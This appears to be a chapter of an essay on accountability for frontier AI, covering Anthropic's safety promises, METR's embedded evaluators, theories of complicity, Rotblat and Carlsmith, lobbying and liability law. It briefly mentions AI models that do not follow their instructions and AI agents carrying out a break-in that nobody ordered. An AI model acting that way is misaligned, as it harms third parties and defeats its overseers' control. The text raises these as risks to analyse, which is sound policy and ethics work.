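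By November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to Nolan. Anthropic has given up things that a purely commercial company would have kept, which suggests that its concern for safety is not only for show. But it chose the timing and scale of most of these sacrifices, and it withdrew the one promise that could have forced it to make a much larger sacrifice.

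### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to give outsiders something more reliable than a company's word. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

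This was much more access than METR had before. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of a report Anthropic published in February, METR had worked largely from documents. It read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. That let METR check Anthropic's reasoning, but a reviewer who sees only what the company sends may not know what else to ask for.

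The first results of the new arrangement appeared on 5 November. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speedup came from AI's own help. The public needs information like this to judge whether a developer is moving too fast, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

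METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

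Anthropic said that the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, since a company that published its best methods would make the race faster. But the evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving would often also help its rivals catch up. A government inspector with a legal right to the data could see all of it without publishing any, and could act on it.

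Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. Under Anthropic's own policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports may not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone at the company. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, but only people who know the individuals can tell how serious those ties are.

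Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Six people who can read internal documents and talk to staff are likely to notice some things that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet, and expelling them would make news. However, they can only report a danger and cannot stop the company from creating it.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published what it said it would. Anthropic promised in February to issue a risk report every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August. Checking the reasoning is harder. Outside review of these reports became compulsory in February only for models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one, and only if the public version left out important information. Anthropic judges whether a model has reached that threshold,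 and it had updated the threshold by August. METR's estimate that progress had doubled does not settle whether a model had met the original threshold, because the estimate uses a different starting point.

Anthropic also grades its own progress on safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building a method that finds weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic reported success in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal is demanding and useful, but the company chose it, ran the comparison and announced the result.

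The table compares the main promises.

| Promise | What happened | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | OpenAI never invoked it | Very little, because OpenAI decides whether it applies |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards lag behind capabilities | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 | The wording and date of each version |
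| Anthropic, February 2026: publish regular risk reports | A report appeared in August | The public text, but not the redacted parts |
| Anthropic, September 2026: admit embedded evaluators | METR published its first findings in November | METR's conclusions, but little of the best evidence |
| Anthropic, November 2026: delay a training run until at least January | The delay was under way in early December | Nothing directly, though evaluators could report a breach |

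Former employees can supply some of the missing information, as Coxon did, if they are free to speak. Anthropic once had some departing staff sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. It stopped in 2024, after outsiders had begun to expose the practice, and in its 2026 policy it promises not to use such agreements to keep anyone from raising safety concerns.

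Outsiders have no way to check whether a company would stop if its leaders lost faith in their own strategy. Amodei says Anthropic would, and he may well mean it, but that promise takes effect only when the people with the strongest reasons to believe in the company stop believing in it. He could make the promise about January easier to check by publishing beforehand what progress on security and alignment would satisfy him, and letting METR say whether Anthropic had made it.

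## How responsibility divides among founders, employees, investors and governments

Hundreds of people build a frontier model, others fund it, and governments allow it. If the model later killed many people, nearly everyone involved could truthfully say the decision had not been theirs alone.

### Many hands

In government, so many officials shape a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) calls this the problem of many hands. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies it to oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks. Blaming only individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the disaster, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, regardless of how much each did.

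Thompson holds a person responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, since it would excuse everybody. An engineer who helps to train a dangerous model is therefore one of the causes of any harm it does, even if ten other people wanted her job and she had a good reason for taking it.

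He is also wary of officials who say they had no choice. They usually mean that they did not choose their options, but they are still responsible for the one they took. American regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, he writes, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety. Likewise, a founder who cannot end the AI race still decides how much of the company's computing power goes to safety research.

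Responsibility is easier to divide when we ask about specific decisions. Thousands of people might contribute to an AI catastrophe, but perhaps only two of them would have approved a training run after an earlier model failed a test. Anthropic's policy specifies which two executives judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, so outsiders would at least know whom to ask.

Thompson admits that this leaves something out, because each person's mistake can look trivial next to the disaster they produced together. He proposes appointing overseers in advance to find and correct faults in how an organisation makes decisions, so that everyone knows whom to hold responsible if they fail. The overseers should be independent and well informed, but he notes that these aims conflict, since inside knowledge often comes from friendships with insiders. METR's evaluators at Anthropic have the same difficulty.

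### Taking part and contributing

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit or share in. In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz gives the examples of owning shares in a company that does business in a country that jails dissidents, and helping design a car that its maker knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. He thinks people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, he applies this to the bombing of Dresden in 1945. A single aircraft made almost no difference to the firestorm, but everyone in the raid meant to play a part in it, so in his view everyone is accountable for the whole.

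Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist whose university research is funded by the American Defense Department and will probably be used in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's project, so she takes part in that project even if she tells herself otherwise.

Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, doubts that this is enough, because people who are good at deceiving themselves can easily separate their work from its purpose. She asks whether a person's description of their job is consistent with the rules of the institution they work for. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption while the camps kept operating. The test is also useful for AI companies, though they are nothing like the SS. A safety researcher's claim that her job is to protect the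 public is accurate only if the company lets her findings change what it does.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz conflates taking part in a shared wrong with helping someone else commit one. In a 2017 summary of the book, published under the same title, they write that people who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. An accomplice contributes secondarily to someone else's wrong and may be much less to blame.

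How much less depends on four things. One common way of writing their account, which appears in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, is

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*).

Here *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is how much the accomplice contributed, and *S* is how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* is how responsible they are for helping, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that it was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an *R* of zero, so he is not to blame. Frontier researchers can usually find other well-paid work, so they can seldom claim to have acted under such pressure. Someone who dislikes the wrongdoer's purpose has an *S* of zero but can still be to blame for what they contributed.

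The contribution counts for more if it comes late in the chain of causes, is hard to reverse, or includes making the plan. It also counts for more if it is essential. Lepora and Goodin measure this by looking at all the ways in which the wrong could happen:

centrality = (probability of the ways that need the contribution) / (probability of all the ways).

Suppose a gunman has a 90% chance of hitting his victim, and a second gunman is certain to hit if the first misses. The first gunman's centrality is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. A guard who let them both into the building has a centrality of 1, although he fired no shots. A ready replacement therefore lowers a person's centrality, because it adds ways for the wrong to happen without them, but rarely reduces that centrality to zero.

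### Four people behind a frontier model

People can be complicit only in a wrong, so if a company is fully justified in building a dangerous system and wrongs nobody by doing so, the question of complicity does not arise. Suppose, then, that a company wrongs the public by training a model that it believes could kill everyone.

A founder who sets her company's pace is a co-principal because she makes the plan. She also contributes to what rivals do if they speed up to keep up with her. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, with 6 percentage points coming from her company's system, 4 from rivals that hurried because of her, and 10 from rivals that would have gone just as fast anyway. Her centrality to the catastrophe is then (6 + 4)/20, or 0.5. Her centrality to her company's decision to endanger people is 1, because the company could not have made that decision without her.

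The role of a researcher who makes models more capable depends on where she works. An academic who publishes a faster training method is a contributor, like the inventor of a better face-recognition method that a dictatorship later uses. A researcher who designs the company's next training run is more like a consultant who installs that dictatorship's surveillance system, and she is a co-principal if she has adopted the company's plan as her own. Her centrality is usually low. It is 0.05 if the catastrophe depends on her ideas in only 1 of the 20 points. But small teams have sometimes found methods that the whole field then copied, and their centrality would be far higher.

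The safety researcher is the hardest case. Suppose her technique stops a model from explaining how to make weapons but also makes it reliable enough for banks to buy, and their money pays for a stronger model. If she knows this, she contributes to the company's wrongdoing even though she does not share its purpose. Lepora and Goodin allow that such a contribution can be the lesser evil, as when an aid agency supplies a warlord because people would otherwise starve. They think the agency should still admit that supplying him is an evil.

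How much a safety researcher contributes to building dangerous systems depends on her work. Tests that show when a model is deceiving people help regulators more than they help the sales department. A rough way to judge other research is whether the company would have paid for it if it had cared only about revenue. If so, she is partly doing product development and needs a stronger reason to believe that the research makes the public safer.

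An early investor is further from the harm than the company's employees are, but the company might not have started without his money. He cannot undo that contribution by selling his shares, because the company has already spent the money. Someone who buys his shares gives the company no money, but such purchases help keep the share price high enough for it to raise more. The early investor also profits only if the company succeeds, so he shares its purpose more than a safety researcher does.

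If an investor gives his profits to safety research, that is a separate good act and does not reduce his contribution to building dangerous systems, just as paying for a burns unit would not reduce a shareholder's part in selling cars that catch fire. The whole plan could still be the best use of the money if the donations prevent more harm than the investment causes. On either view, Tallinn seems right to admit that his investments are open to criticism.

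| Person | How essential | How close to the harm | Shares the aim of building fast | Lepora and Goodin's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Often | Close | Yes | Co-principal |
| Capability researcher at the company | Rarely | Close | Usually | Co-principal, or a serious contributor |
| Safety researcher | Rarely | Fairly close | No | Contributor, perhaps to a lesser evil |
| Early investor | Sometimes | Distant | Partly | Contributor, whatever he gives away later |

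Kutz would hold all four groups accountable, since each intentionally takes part in the company's project. He accepts that people should respond differently to different participants, but his principle does not distinguish a safety researcher from a colleague who makes models more capable. Lepora and Goodin's account does, and most people would surely agree that the difference matters. The weakness of their account is that everyone has to estimate their own purpose and importance, and few people will find that they were essential to a catastrophe. Kutz's principle is a useful check on a safety researcher who talks about what "they" are building, because it treats her as a participant too.

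### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat began to study atomic weapons in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build them first, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in January 1944. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb program. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat writes that "the whole purpose" of his being there was gone, so he asked to leave.

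Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. The most common reason they gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought that, apart from these scientists with a conscience, most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

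Saving lives in the war with Japan was a serious reason to stay on the Manhattan Project, so not everyone who stayed was making excuses. But it wasn't the reason they had joined, and people who have spent years on a project often find a new reason to finish it. The rivals that Anthropic's staff worry about are plainly still building, so Rotblat's example does not show that the staff should leave now. It would apply if those rivals stopped, and an employee who joined because of them should decide beforehand what she would do then. Rotblat also came to think his fear of a German bomb had been groundless, since even the Americans took so long to make one. A sincere fear of Chinese superintelligence could turn out to be just as mistaken.

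Leaving a project does not erase a person's earlier contribution to it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, someone who helps to plan a robbery and then backs out is a full partner in the plan and a contributor to the robbery, though not one of the robbers. Rotblat similarly contributed to the bombing of Hiroshima, and Coxon will have contributed to any harm that comes from the models he helped to train.

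His departure also had little effect on the others. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His influence came later, when he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

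### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the dangers of AI for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, then joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic could be the company responsible. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence, because the best one he knows is to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem. He does not think cures and economic growth currently justify the danger, which leaves only the defence that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

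His reasons for joining are mostly about his own work. He thinks his background suits him to improve the written description of Claude's character, which may matter in ways nobody foresees as models become more powerful. He also wanted to see from inside how a frontier company behaves. He thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic than without it, because the company is unusually likely to share evidence of danger and support regulation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. But even if he is wrong about the company, he thinks he could be right to work there as long as his own work does good.

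That is a reasonable position, but it depends on how much good the work does. Carlsmith raises the objection that most of the danger may come from models that don't follow their instructions, and better instructions would not help with those. He replies that some danger comes from models that follow flawed instructions, much as King Midas's wish was granted too literally. So the case for his choice rests on helping with a fairly small part of the problem and on what he hopes to learn.

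One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and suggested that he campaign for a treaty instead. Carlsmith supports coordinated restraint but thinks that safety research must continue too, since a pause is useful largely because it gives that research more time. Another reader, in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, asked why he was willing to accept Anthropic shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith plans to live so that he can comfortably afford to leave and to see the shares lose their value. He could still want the money without needing it, and he admits that some risk remains, so refusing the shares would have been a better answer.

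People who refuse to work at any frontier company often think some acts are wrong even for someone who would do them slightly better than the next person. For example, nobody may join a murder plot on the grounds that his own method is a little less likely to work. This is a strong objection to a founder who builds a slightly safer superintelligence, but a weaker one to Carlsmith, who is more like someone who joins the plotters hoping to change what they do.

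Others worry that their presence would improve the company's reputation, or that they would lose the freedom to criticise it. Carlsmith shares both worries. He published his doubts partly so that nobody would mistake his joining for an endorsement, and he arranged to write about AI without Anthropic's approval except when writing about his work there. He says that losing the ability to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave.

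### What would show that staying gives influence

An employee who stays at a company to influence it is claiming that it would have acted differently without her. This is hard to check because most of the relevant meetings are private, and managers would often have made the decisions she wanted even if she had not pushed for them.

The best evidence that an employee can influence her company would be a decision that she had asked for beforehand, that required the company to give something up, and that its managers had been about to make differently. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns comes close. The safety researchers who broke with Anthropic in 2026 are evidence against such influence, since people who can change a company's course have less reason to leave it. Carlsmith is wary of expecting Anthropic to do the right thing if doing so would cripple it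 commercially, which is when employees' influence would be most valuable.

A researcher who stays at an AI company because she believes she can influence it could make that belief easier to test by writing down what she hopes to change within a year and showing the list to someone outside the company. If nothing on the list has changed by then, she should stop counting influence among her reasons for staying. She would also have more influence if she and her colleagues agreed on what they would refuse to do, because a company that can replace one researcher who threatens to resign would struggle to replace fifty at once.

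To justify staying, an employee must also have more influence inside the company than she could have outside it. Coxon reached a vast audience by resigning, though few people would have listened if he had never worked at the companies he criticised. Someone who stays can still resign later, when it might do more good, but that option has no value if she would never use it.

### Whether the law's silence is permission

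A developer could say that citizens disagree about AI, that a democracy settles such disagreements by making laws, and that a company that obeys the laws need not adopt the views of its most worried critics. This defence is good if lawmakers have understood a danger and decided to allow it, but much weaker if they have decided nothing.

American lawmakers were closer to the second position in 2026. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, ARI and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders to urge binding safety standards, and complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' unreleased models could do (ARI, 2026). Legislators cannot give informed permission for something they know so little about,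 so a developer that wants to rely on their permission must at least have told them what it knows.

Courts do not always accept the lack of a legal requirement as an excuse either. In 1932 an American appeals court found the owners of two tugs at fault for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. No law required radios, and many other owners did not supply them, but the court thought a careful owner would have.

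The government also bears some responsibility. Lepora and Goodin define connivance as tacitly assenting to a wrong, and count it as complicity when it encourages the wrongdoer. American officials know about the danger and have shown they can act quickly. If companies go ahead partly because they expect nobody to stop them, the officials are contributing. That does not make the companies less responsible, just as a burglar is no less guilty because a police officer looked away.

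### Lobbying against limits

A developer that has lobbied to prevent regulation can hardly defend itself by pointing out that no regulation prohibited what it did, at least if its lobbying made a difference or was meant to. It is in the same position as a motorist who persuaded the council not to set a speed limit and then, after a crash, pointed out that there was no limit.

But a company can oppose a particular bill without opposing limits. It may know that a rule is unworkable, and lawmakers need to hear that. It keeps the defence if it gives its reasons publicly and supports another rule that would protect people equally well.

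Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The government would also have to show a court that the catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is a chance of one in 5,000 a year, so a risk could be far above that limit without being imminent.

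Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft AI bill undermines the company's claim that leading the field lets it press for adequate laws. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could even make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", and the company promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

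Anthropic proposed giving the federal government power to block models, so it has not simply lobbied against having a law. Six weeks later Amodei called for a stronger law. The October draft will look like a mistake if Anthropic presses Congress for the stronger law, but if it presses for the weaker one, it cannot cite the law's weakness as permission to build.

### Making developers pay

When many employees contribute to a harm, liability law can make the company pay without first working out which of them was at fault. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company could not then avoid paying for a break-in by its AI agents by arguing that nobody had told them to do it.

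Other proposals have similar aims. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), though their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls to replace it. Part of the debate there is about who should be responsible for harm that a system causes during testing, before it goes on sale.

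Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, or 1% of the expected damage. Insurance would help only if insurers could pay for a disaster of that size.

Shareholders and employees risk even less than the company does, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth and employees usually keep the salaries they have already earned. So liability gives a developer a good reason to prevent break-ins and fraud, but to address the largest dangers, governments would have to set limits before anyone built the system.
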